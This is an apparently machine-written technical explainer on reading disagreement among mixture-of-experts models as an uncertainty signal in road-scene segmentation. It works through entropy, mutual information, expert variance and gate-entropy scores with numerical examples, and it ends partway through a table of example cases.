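# Expert disagreement in mixture-of-experts models as an uncertainty signal

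## Mixtures of experts, ensembles and uncertain predictions

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of several sub-models, called experts, with weights that depend on the input. The experts give nearly the same answer on many inputs, but when they differ, the disagreement may be informative. If two models that learned the same task label an input differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the combined prediction probably deserves less trust.

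An uncertainty warning is useful because nobody knows the right answer when the model makes a prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes a post office that sorts letters by zip code and could pass the doubtful ones to a human.

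### What a classifier puts out

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural classifier usually computes one number per class and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over the classes, written p(c|x), the probability of class c given the input x.

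In semantic segmentation, a classifier labels every pixel in an image, such as a photograph from a car's front camera. For a pixel near the kerb, it might output a probability of 0.58 for pavement and 0.42 for road. The predicted label is then pavement, and the classifier's confidence is the largest probability, 0.58.

A network's softmax confidence takes no extra computation to obtain, but it can mislead. On inputs far from its training data, the network extrapolates, and the softmax can turn the extrapolated numbers into a probability close to 1. Gal and Ghahramani therefore warn against reading a high softmax output as a sign that the model is certain. In May 2016, an assisted driving system had its first fatal crash after its perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer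 Vision?*, suggest that a high uncertainty value on that prediction might have helped to avoid the crash. One way to get an uncertainty value is to compare several predictions for the same input.

### The mixture and its gate

A mixture of classifiers computes a weighted sum:

p(c|x) = Σ_e w_e(x) · p_e(c|x)

Here p_e(c|x) is the probability that expert e gives to class c for the input x, w_e(x) is the weight of expert e for that input, and the sum runs over all experts. A separate component, the gate, computes the weights from the input. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the weighted sum is also a probability distribution.

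Suppose one expert was trained on city streets and another on highways. For the pixel near the kerb, the city expert gives 0.7 to pavement and 0.3 to road, and the highway expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. If the gate assigns weights of 0.8 to the city expert and 0.2 to the highway expert for a city scene, the mixture gives pavement 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. A plain average would give pavement only 0.40, so the label would be road.

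This form of the design comes from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). They wanted to prevent interference, in which a single network learns several subtasks slowly because the weight changes that help with one disturb the others. Earlier systems had measured the error of the blended output, which made every expert compensate for the others' errors. Jacobs and colleagues instead measured each expert's error on the whole answer, in proportion to its gate weight, so the experts competed for cases and specialised. Their test used four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts matched the accuracy of conventional networks, 90 per cent on the 25 speakers kept for testing, after about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up with gate weights of practically zero.

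The correction an expert receives on a training case shrinks with the weight the gate gives it, so an expert that gets little weight on some kind of input hardly learns from it. Its predictions on such inputs can be almost anything, so a large disagreement between it and the other experts need not mean that the input is hard.

### Whole models or layers, soft or hard routing

In a model-level mixture, every expert is a complete model with its own class probabilities, so the weighted sum above applies directly. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) built such a mixture for road scenes in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained one expert on 6,132 urban images and another on 6,132 highway images, froze both, and trained the gate on the two sets combined. Some versions also had a small extra layer after the gate.

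In a layer-level mixture, the experts are blocks inside one network, usually a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A set of parallel blocks replaces the feed-forward block in some of its layers, and a gate, here called a router, sets how much weight each one gets. Each block outputs a hidden vector, a list of numbers that the later layers process further. This vector contains no class probabilities, and two such vectors can differ without changing the final prediction.

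Layer-level mixtures are attractive because they make a model larger with little extra computation. Zhang, Song and Bi (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, name better performance at minimal computing overhead as the design's main strength. The overhead is low because most of the network stays idle for any one input. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer with 64 experts, of which only two run for each input.

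A second distinction is between soft routing, which weights several experts for one input, and hard routing, which sends the input to a single expert. Technical papers more often use the terms dense gating, in which every expert contributes, and sparse gating, in which only the k experts with the highest scores do. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) defines the terms this way. Sparse gating is hard routing when k = 1 and soft routing over a small set of experts when k is 2 or more. Hard routing produces only one expert output per input, so there is no other output to compare it with unless the unselected experts are also run.

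### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Most of what researchers know about disagreement as a warning sign comes from two other methods. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from the same data and differ only through randomness in training. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), every network trains on the entire training set, but each starts from different random parameters and gets the examples in a different random order. The ensemble averages the networks' class probabilities with equal weights, and the recommended default is five networks. Bagging, an older technique that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, gave worse results in the same paper; a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

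Networks in an ensemble that start from different random weights tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data, because they have all fitted the same labels. The data don't constrain their predictions on other inputs, so the different starts can lead to different predictions. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* with an ensemble of 15 networks whose predictions spread out where data are sparse. They also describe ensembles as one of the most computationally demanding methods available, since each network must be trained separately and run on every new input.

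Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, each time with different units off. They take the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. The method doesn't change the network, so it works on any existing model trained with dropout. One of their demonstrations extrapolates the carbon dioxide record of the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii well beyond the training data. The ordinary network predicted a senseless value with confidence, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a value that was still senseless but had a wide band of uncertainty.

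A mixture of experts can weight its members differently for each input, whereas ensembles and repeated dropout passes weight every prediction equally. The gate may give an expert nearly all the weight on one image and almost none on the next. The experts have often learned from different data as well, which changes what their disagreement can mean. For example, a city expert and a highway expert may disagree about a zebra crossing because the highway expert's training data contained very few of them. If the gate gives most of the weight to the city expert, the mixture's prediction can be correct even though its experts disagree strongly.

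Pavlitska and colleagues use "ensemble" to mean an equal-weight average of their urban and highway experts. They point out that this is not a deep ensemble, whose members would all be trained on the same images.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as inherent randomness in the process that generates the data, such as wrong labels, or as overlap between classes. More examples of the same sort do not remove it, but a new measurement might, such as the more reliable clinical test that Bhatt and colleagues mention. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate.

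Road images show both kinds of uncertainty. In the segmentation maps of Kendall and Gal, aleatoric uncertainty is high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the uncertainty at edges to contradictory training labels, because people make most of their labelling mistakes at boundaries, such as those between pavement and road. In another image, the model failed to recognise a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rose but aleatoric uncertainty did not. The textbook's explanation is that the model had not been trained on similar pavements.

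Whether disagreement between models measures epistemic uncertainty depends on how the term is defined, and researchers define it differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a learner predicting a yes-or-no outcome that has narrowed the possibilities to two: either the probability of "yes" is 0 or it is 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it is defined as disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many plausible models remain, since only two are left. A third definition depends on how much training data lay near the input, which the example does not specify. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers having only two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for more than two quantities. The two terms are still useful as a rough guide to whether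 more data would help.

### Calibration and distribution shift

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard example, given by Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They found that a modern image network with 110 layers was more accurate than a small older one but much too confident, while the older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most accurate image models of their time were also among the best calibrated, so overconfidence is not a fixed property of large networks and should be checked for in each model.

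Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that answers "10 per cent" for every patient is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the predicted probability. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a cancer screening tool that calls in a doctor whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.05. An underconfident tool wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one leads to patients getting treatment they do not need or missing treatment they do. A measure of disagreement can rank inputs from less to more doubtful, but it is not a probability of error, so someone has to fit it to observed mistakes before a threshold like 0.05 means anything.

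Any such fit relies on the data staying the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. Blurred cameras and heavier fog or rain than the designers expected have a similar effect. These are cases of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels do not, so a pedestrian at night should still be labelled a pedestrian. A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for Europe is a harder case, because the correct label may not be among the model's classes.

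An uncertainty signal would be most useful under distribution shift, where predicted probabilities also tend to be unreliable. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test images in 16 ways at five strengths and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on the distorted images. A disagreement signal that works on ordinary test images therefore has to be tested again under shift.

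### What the signal costs

Using a mixture's own experts to estimate uncertainty is practical because the model already does much of the computation. Turning an existing model into a five-member deep ensemble requires training four more networks and running all five on every input. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training but still runs the network several times on each input. A model-level mixture with soft routing already computes each expert's class probabilities to form its weighted sum, so comparing them adds only a little arithmetic. Pavlitska and colleagues took their uncertainty values from such a mixture without changing its architecture.

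Running two complete experts takes about as much compute as running a two-member ensemble, plus the gate, so the signal takes little extra compute only if a mixture is already in use or wanted for other reasons. Hard routing removes most of this advantage, since the idle experts would have to run as well. Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* that a sparse layer-level mixture takes roughly as much compute to run as an ordinary network of the same base design, but it combines its experts internally and produces a single prediction, while an ensemble produces several. Any sign of disagreement in such a mixture has to come from the router's weights or the hidden vectors.

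## Computing the four scores from an existing mixture

Predictive entropy, mutual information and expert variance measure how the experts' class distributions spread and differ. Gate entropy depends only on the gate's weights. Pavlitska and colleagues adapted predictive entropy and mutual information from work on ensembles, added expert variance, and computed all four scores from mixtures they had trained for an earlier project.

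Suppose a pixel can be either pavement or road. The city expert gives the two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), the highway expert gives (0.2, 0.8), and the gate assigns a weight of 0.7 to the city expert and 0.3 to the highway expert. The mixture's output is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for pavement and 0.31 for road.

### Collecting the outputs

The procedure first runs the input through the gate and every expert, and saves the gate's weights and each expert's class probabilities. In segmentation, each expert produces a separate distribution for every pixel, but the simplest gates produce one weight per expert for the whole image.

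A useful next step is to check that the saved numbers reproduce the model's output, because not every mixture averages probabilities. The road-scene mixtures in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) apply a final softmax after the weighted sum, and some versions insert a convolutional layer before that softmax. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a mixture of five small experts in which the gate applies its weights to the experts' logits, the raw numbers that go into a softmax.

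Averaging logits gives a different answer from averaging probabilities. In the pixel example, the log-odds of pavement are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the city expert and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for the highway expert. Their weighted sum is 1.12, which corresponds to a pavement probability of 0.754 instead of 0.69. If the model averages logits, scores based on the weighted sum of probabilities describe a slightly different model from the one making the predictions.

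### Choosing how to average

Predictive entropy and mutual information both need one distribution, written p̄(c|x), that combines the experts. Pavlitska and colleagues consider three ways to get it.

**Equal weights.** With N experts, the plain average is

p̄(c|x) = (1/N) Σ_e p_e(c|x)

This is the usual choice for ensembles. It works with any gate, and the result can be compared directly with an ensemble of the same experts. But it doesn't use the gate, so the result describes that ensemble rather than the mixture. In the example it gives (0.55, 0.45), a near tie, although the mixture assigns pavement more than twice the probability of the other class.

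**Gate weights.** Weighting each expert by w_e(x) makes p̄ equal to the mixture's output, (0.69, 0.31). The argument for this choice is that the user acts on the mixture's prediction, so the score should describe the uncertainty of that prediction. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) makes this point more generally, treating uncertainty as arising from prediction with a particular model and matching the measure to that model.

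Gate weighting requires a single weight for each expert, which some gates don't provide. A class-wise gate, for example, gives each expert a separate weight for each class. Suppose it gives the city and highway experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for pavement, but 0.2 and 0.8 for road. Pavement then gets 0.69 as before, while road gets 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66, so the two add up to 1.35, which is more than 1.

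Rescaling them would produce a valid distribution, from which predictive entropy could be computed. But mutual information also requires an average of the experts' entropies. Each expert has one entropy for its whole distribution but a separate weight for each class, so there is no basis for choosing between 0.7 and 0.2 as the weight for the city expert's entropy. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore use gate weighting only with simple gates.

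Class-wise weights can also give a pixel a final label that matches neither expert's. Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider and colleagues (2020) counted these pixels in *Using Mixture of Expert Models to Gain Insights into Semantic Segmentation*. On their three test sets, which were based on road type, such pixels made up 0.2 to 0.52 per cent of the total with a class-wise gate and less than 0.0002 per cent with a simple gate.

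**Stacking.** The stacked average treats the mixture's output as one more member:

p̄(c|x) = (p_MoE(c|x) + Σ_e p_e(c|x)) / (N + 1)

Here p_MoE is the mixture's output, and in the example it is (0.597, 0.403). Stacking uses the final output but not the weights, so it works with class-wise gates and with layers added after the weighted sum. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the added member is not independent of the experts and may make them look closer together than they are.

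For a simple gate, stacking also dilutes the gate's influence. The stacked average weights each expert by (1 + w_e)/(N + 1), where N is the number of experts, so gate weights of (0.7, 0.3) become (0.567, 0.433). The dilution increases with N. With ten experts, one that holds all the gate's weight would count only twice as much as each of the others.

### Predictive entropy and mutual information

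The Shannon entropy of a distribution p over K classes is

H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses the base-2 logarithm, which gives bits; dividing a value in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) reports its values in nats, with a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693. For 38 classes the maximum is 3.64 nats, so a threshold chosen for one set of classes doesn't carry over to another.

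Predictive entropy is the entropy of the combined distribution:

PE(x) = H(p̄(·|x))

For the mixture's output of (0.69, 0.31) this is 0.619 nats, or 89 per cent of the maximum for two classes. A high value can arise because each expert is unsure or because confident experts contradict each other. Mutual information separates the two by subtracting the experts' average entropy:

MI(x) = H(p̄(·|x)) − Σ_e v_e H(p_e(·|x))

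The v_e are the same weights used to compute p̄. The city expert's entropy is 0.325 and the highway expert's is 0.500. With gate weights, their average is 0.7 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.500 = 0.378, so the mutual information is 0.619 − 0.378 = 0.241. With equal weights, it is 0.688 − 0.413 = 0.275. The stacked form includes the mixture, whose entropy is 0.619, as a third member with weight 1/3, and the mutual information is 0.674 − 0.482 = 0.193.

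Sale and colleagues describe the standard reading of this subtraction, in which the average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty and the remainder represents epistemic uncertainty. That reading may not suit experts trained on different data.

An easy mistake is to use different weights in the two terms. If the gate assigned weights of (0.99, 0.01), the mixture's entropy would be 0.340. Subtracting the unweighted average of the experts' entropies, 0.413, would give −0.073, which is meaningless because the quantity cannot be negative. Using the same weights in both terms prevents this, because the entropy of the experts' averaged distribution is never lower than the average of their entropies.

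*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that mutual information also equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is Σ_c p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The divergence from the mixture's output is 0.126 for the city expert and 0.511 for the highway expert, and the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.126 + 0.3 × 0.511, is again 0.241. This version shows how much each expert contributes. The highway expert accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, despite its smaller weight.

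### Expert variance and gate entropy

Expert variance measures how far the experts' probabilities lie from the mixture's output:

EV(x, c) = (1/N) Σ_e (p_e(c|x) − p_MoE(c|x))²

For pavement, the distances are 0.9 − 0.69 = 0.21 and 0.2 − 0.69 = −0.49. The average of their squares is 0.142, in units of squared probability. The square root, 0.377, is easier to read as a typical distance between an expert and the mixture.

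The formula gives one value per class. With two classes the values are equal, but with more they usually differ, and the implementer has to choose whether to sum them, average them or keep only the value for the predicted class. Summing and averaging rank inputs identically but put the scores on different scales. Keeping only the predicted class's value can also change the ranking, so a reported expert variance is hard to reproduce without knowing which option was used.

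For a single class, the expert variance of a mixture with N experts is at most (N − 1)/N, or 0.5 for two experts. It reaches this limit when the mixture puts all its weight on one expert that gives the class a probability of 1 and every other expert gives it 0.

Gate entropy applies the entropy formula to the gate's weights:

GE(x) = −Σ_e w_e(x) ln w_e(x)

Gate entropy ranges from zero, when one expert has all the weight, to ln N, when all experts have equal weight. The example gives 0.611 nats out of a possible 0.693. The experts' predictions don't enter the formula, so the value would still be 0.611 if both experts gave the same probabilities. A simple gate gives only one entropy per image, which can't show which pixels are uncertain. A class-wise gate has one set of weights, and so one entropy, for each class.

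*Don't Collapse Your Features* uses a simpler routing score, one minus the largest gate weight, which would be 0.3 here. For two experts, it ranks inputs in the same order as gate entropy. For three or more, it can miss differences that entropy detects. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both score 0.4, but their entropies are 0.673 and 0.950.

*Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes predictive entropy, mutual information and expert variance as heuristics without guaranteed calibration.

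### When one expert gets nearly all the weight

The choice of score matters most when the gate strongly favours one expert. If the two experts' predictions stay the same but the gate's weights change from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.99, 0.01), the mixture gives pavement a probability of 0.893.

| Score | Upper bound | Gate (0.7, 0.3) | Gate (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, gate weights | ln K | 0.619 | 0.340 |
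| Mutual information, gate weights | gate entropy or predictive entropy, whichever is lower | 0.241 | 0.013 |
| Mutual information, equal weights | ln N or ln K, whichever is lower | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Mutual information, stacked | ln N or ln K, whichever is lower | 0.193 | 0.250 |
| Expert variance, pavement | (N − 1)/N | 0.142 | 0.240 |
| Gate entropy | ln N | 0.611 | 0.056 |

Gate-weighted mutual information falls almost to zero, while expert variance rises by more than two thirds. The experts disagree exactly as much as before, so both changes come entirely from how each formula uses the gate.

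Suppose we produce a label by drawing an expert at random, with the gate's weights as the probabilities, and then drawing a class from that expert's distribution. Mutual information measures how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about the class. It falls when we almost always draw the city expert, because learning which expert we drew then adds almost no information.

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, give the inequality behind this. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' entropies, and at most that average plus the entropy of the weights. They state it for continuous variables, but the same steps work for classes. Subtracting the average entropy throughout gives

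0 ≤ MI(x) ≤ GE(x)

Mutual information is at its lower limit when all the experts give the same distribution, and at its upper limit when their distributions don't overlap, so that the drawn class reveals which expert it came from. Experts with outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the original gate would have a mutual information of 0.611, equal to the gate entropy. As *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks* (2021) notes, mutual information with a class label also cannot exceed the entropy of that label. In a mixture, the label's entropy is the predictive entropy.

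With the weights at (0.99, 0.01), gate entropy is 0.056, so gate-weighted mutual information cannot exceed 0.056 however much the experts differ. The highway expert's divergence from the mixture grows from 0.511 to 1.310, but its weight shrinks by a factor of thirty. Under hard routing, gate entropy and mutual information are both zero for every input.

Expert variance has no such limit because it counts every expert equally. It splits into two parts. Let m(c|x) be the plain mean of the experts' probabilities. Each expert's distance from the mixture is its distance from m plus the distance from m to the mixture. Squaring and averaging these sums leaves no cross term, since the distances from a plain mean add up to zero:

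EV(x, c) = (1/N) Σ_e (p_e(c|x) − m(c|x))² + (m(c|x) − p_MoE(c|x))²

The plain mean for pavement is 0.55, and the spread around it is 0.35² = 0.1225 under both gates. Under the original gate, the gap between the mean and the mixture is 0.14, which adds 0.14² = 0.0196 for a total of 0.142. With the weights at (0.99, 0.01), the gap is 0.343, which adds 0.343² = 0.1176 for a total of 0.240. The increase therefore measures how far the gate has moved the prediction from an equal-weight average, so for a fixed pair of experts, expert variance is lowest when the gate weights them equally.

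Stacked mutual information also rises, from 0.193 to 0.250. The added member used to lie between the two experts but now nearly coincides with the city expert.

Which behaviour is better depends on whether the gate weights the experts correctly. If it is right to give the highway expert almost no weight, as in the earlier zebra-crossing example, a high expert variance is a false alarm. If it mistakenly gives the better expert almost no weight, gate-weighted mutual information is close to zero, and only the scores that still count that expert reflect the disagreement. Saving both expert variance and gate-weighted mutual information adds almost no overhead and shows in which situations the gate's weighting has hidden a disagreement.

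Replacing 1/N with the gate weights gives a variance that depends on the gate, Σ_e w_e(x) (p_e(c|x) − p_MoE(c|x))². It falls from 0.103 to 0.005 when the gate changes, much as mutual information does. This variance is one term in a decomposition that Sale and colleagues apply to each class separately, so that a doctor could, for example, look at the uncertainty about one disease subtype with a costly treatment. The outcome "pavement or not" has a total variance of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. The weighted average of the experts' own variances, p_e(1 − p_e), accounts for 0.111 of this, and the gate-weighted variance between experts accounts for the remaining 0.103.

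In *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026), each expert outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities, and the epistemic uncertainty splits into a part within experts and a part between them. An ordinary mixture has only the between-expert part because each of its experts outputs a single set of probabilities. Getting the within-expert part requires building and training a different model.

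### Mixtures that predict a number

A regression model predicts a number, such as a steering angle, and has no class probabilities. The law of total variance provides a replacement. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, derive it for a network that outputs several weighted Gaussian distributions, and the formula is the same when each Gaussian comes from a separate expert. If expert e predicts a mean μ_e(x) and a variance σ_e²(x), the mixture's prediction is ŷ(x) = Σ_e w_e(x) μ_e(x), and its variance is

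Var(y|x) = Σ_e w_e(x) σ_e²(x) + Σ_e w_e(x) (μ_e(x) − ŷ(x))²

The derivation splits the distance from y to ŷ into the distance from y to an expert's mean and the distance from that mean to ŷ. The cross term vanishes because y averages to μ_e under expert e. The first sum is the noise that the experts predict, and the second is their disagreement. Choi and colleagues used the disagreement term in a driving system that switched to a cautious rule-based controller when the term was high.

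Suppose the city expert predicts a steering angle of 2 degrees with a variance of 1, and the highway expert predicts 12 degrees with a variance of 4. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the combined prediction is 5 degrees. The noise term is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 and the disagreement term is 0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21, for a total of 22.9 squared degrees. Changing the weights to (0.99, 0.01) reduces the disagreement term to 0.99. Like mutual information, this term shrinks toward zero as one expert's weight approaches 1, and it is zero under hard routing. An equal-weight version, with 1/N in place of w_e, would behave like expert variance.

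The example also shows a weakness of variance as a summary. Both experts assign low probability to 5 degrees, which lies three standard deviations from the city expert's mean and three and a half from the highway expert's. The total variance of 22.9 doesn't show that the predictions form two separate groups. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, defend variance because it takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but accept that it may poorly describe distributions with several peaks. Looking at the individual predictions is a simple remedy when there are only a few experts.

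Many regression experts output a prediction but no variance, so a mixture of them provides the disagreement term but not the noise term. *MoGU* (Aviv, Goldberger and Shavit, 2026) gives each expert an additional output for its variance and trains the experts with a loss that penalises both large errors and variances that are too large or too small. It also drops the separate gate and weights each expert in inverse proportion to its variance. Two experts with variances of 1 and 4 would get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This method changes both the training and the predictions, so it goes well beyond reading scores from an existing mixture.

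### The cost of extraction

When a mixture already runs every expert, memory can be a bigger problem than the added arithmetic, at least in segmentation. Pavlitska and colleagues' 2024 experiments used images of 912 × 912 pixels with 38 classes, so one expert's probabilities for one image come to about 31.6 million numbers, or 126 megabytes at four bytes each. A program can avoid storing all of these numbers at once by processing the image in strips or adding up the scores as it goes.

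The computation required is much greater if the gate normally skips some experts. Consider a mixture of ten complete models in which only the two with the highest weights run. Expert variance, equal-weight mutual information and stacked mutual information all require predictions from all ten. Running the other eight multiplies the computation spent on experts by five.

Gate-weighted mutual information can be computed from the two active experts alone, because the skipped experts have zero weight and drop out of both of its terms. However, it then cannot exceed ln 2. Gate entropy also requires running no additional experts, and it is most informative when computed from the gate's weights before selection. Those weights cover all ten experts, so the entropy can reach ln 10 (about 2.30), whereas the weights after selection limit it to ln 2.

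In some designs, skipping an expert would save little computation. In the 2024 road-scene mixtures built on the DeepLabv3+ segmentation network, the gate takes its input from a late layer of both experts, so most of their computation is done before the gate produces its weights. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suggest sharing the early layers between the experts and the gate, which reduces the computation needed to run every expert. The design has to include this sharing from the start, because experts trained separately have different early layers.

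## What expert disagreement does and does not measure

Researchers usually interpret mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This interpretation comes from Bayesian statistics and assumes that the models being compared are alternative explanations of the same data, which specialists in a mixture are not.

### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian model's posterior is a probability distribution over its parameter settings, given the training data. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used the posterior to choose which input people should label next, picking the one whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. That reduction is hard to compute directly when there are many parameters. But it is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so it also equals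 how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. Computing it this way requires only the entropies of predictions.

Suppose two parameter settings are equally plausible, and one gives a pixel a 0.9 probability of being pavement while the other gives it 0.1. The entropy over the two settings is 0.693 nats. If an annotator labels the pixel as pavement, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first setting from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats. The label "road" would instead raise the probability of the second setting to 0.9. Either label removes 0.368 nats of uncertainty about the parameters, which equals the mutual information calculated from the two predictions.

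If both settings gave pavement a probability of 0.5, the predictive entropy would be just as high, but knowing the label would not help determine which setting is right. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a program that chooses inputs by predictive entropy alone can repeatedly select noisy cases.

In this reading, each member of an ensemble is a sample from the posterior. The only requirement *BatchBALD* (2019) gives for using the score is that the model is Bayesian. However, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that researchers often use it with methods whose updating is not Bayesian, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

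### Why a gate's weights are not a posterior

A mixture-of-experts model uses the gate's weights in place of posterior probabilities, so its mutual information is about the expert's identity, not the parameters.

Posterior weights instead measure uncertainty about which candidate model generated the data. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidates generated all the data, so the weights are spread out only while the data are too few to identify that model. If one model has an error rate of 20 per cent and another 19.99 per cent, the second will eventually get all the weight. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) adds that drawing the data again can drastically change which model gets the weight.

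Minka illustrates the difference with three overlapping circles. Each circle is a candidate model, and a point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of them. An equal vote among the three is always right, but Bayesian averaging gets worse with more data because it moves all the weight to one circle.

A gate is meant to combine models, as the vote does. It may give the city expert a weight of 0.95 on a street and 0.05 on a motorway, and these can't both be the probability that the city expert is the one true model. In a Bayesian model, a label that favours one parameter setting also favours it for every other input, whereas in a mixture, a pavement label suggests that the city expert was the better choice for that pixel but gives little evidence about which expert to trust on the motorway. High mutual information in a mixture therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would learn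 much from a label for that input.

Training specialists on different data also makes their disagreement harder to interpret. Samples from a posterior all fit the same data, so their spread indicates a shortage of data. But a highway expert can disagree with a city expert about pavements even if the city expert was trained on thousands of them, because the shortage is only in the highway expert's data, not in the mixture's as a whole. Giving either expert more images from its own domain would not remove the disagreement.

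Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls this sort of uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", meaning that only data from a different source can remove it. Young distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty that shrinks with more of the same data. Young also proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as whatever more training data would remove, can contradict its usual measure, mutual information.

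Pavlitska and colleagues used urban and highway experts and found higher uncertainty near the highway border. They interpreted this in the standard way, as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. That may be correct, but the same pattern could occur if the roadside was unlike the urban expert's training data while the highway expert predicted it correctly.

### Four cases

The following examples use two classes, pavement and road. The expert columns give the probability of pavement, and the gate column gives the city expert's weight. Entropy and mutual information are in nats.

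| Case | City expert | Highway expert | Gate | Predictive entropy | Mutual information, gate weights | Mutual information, equal weights | Expert variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.160 |
| One expert outside its field | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.080 | 0.368 | 0.290 |
| Shared ignorance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
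| Shared bias | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement hidden by the gate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.080 | 0.368 | 0.290 |

**Useful disagreement on an unfamiliar input.** The car enters a brick-paved street shared by cars and pedestrians, and neither training set contained one. The experts extrapolate in different directions, the gate has no basis for weighting one above the other, and the mixture's output is a tie. Every score is well above zero, which correctly warns that the input is unfamiliar.

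This depends on the gate spreading its weight across experts when the scene is unfamiliar, which it may not do. Pavlitska and colleagues found almost no difference in gate entropy between familiar scenes and types of scene missing from the training data. If the gate had given the city expert a weight of 0.95 here, gate-weighted mutual information would have been 0.080 instead of 0.368.

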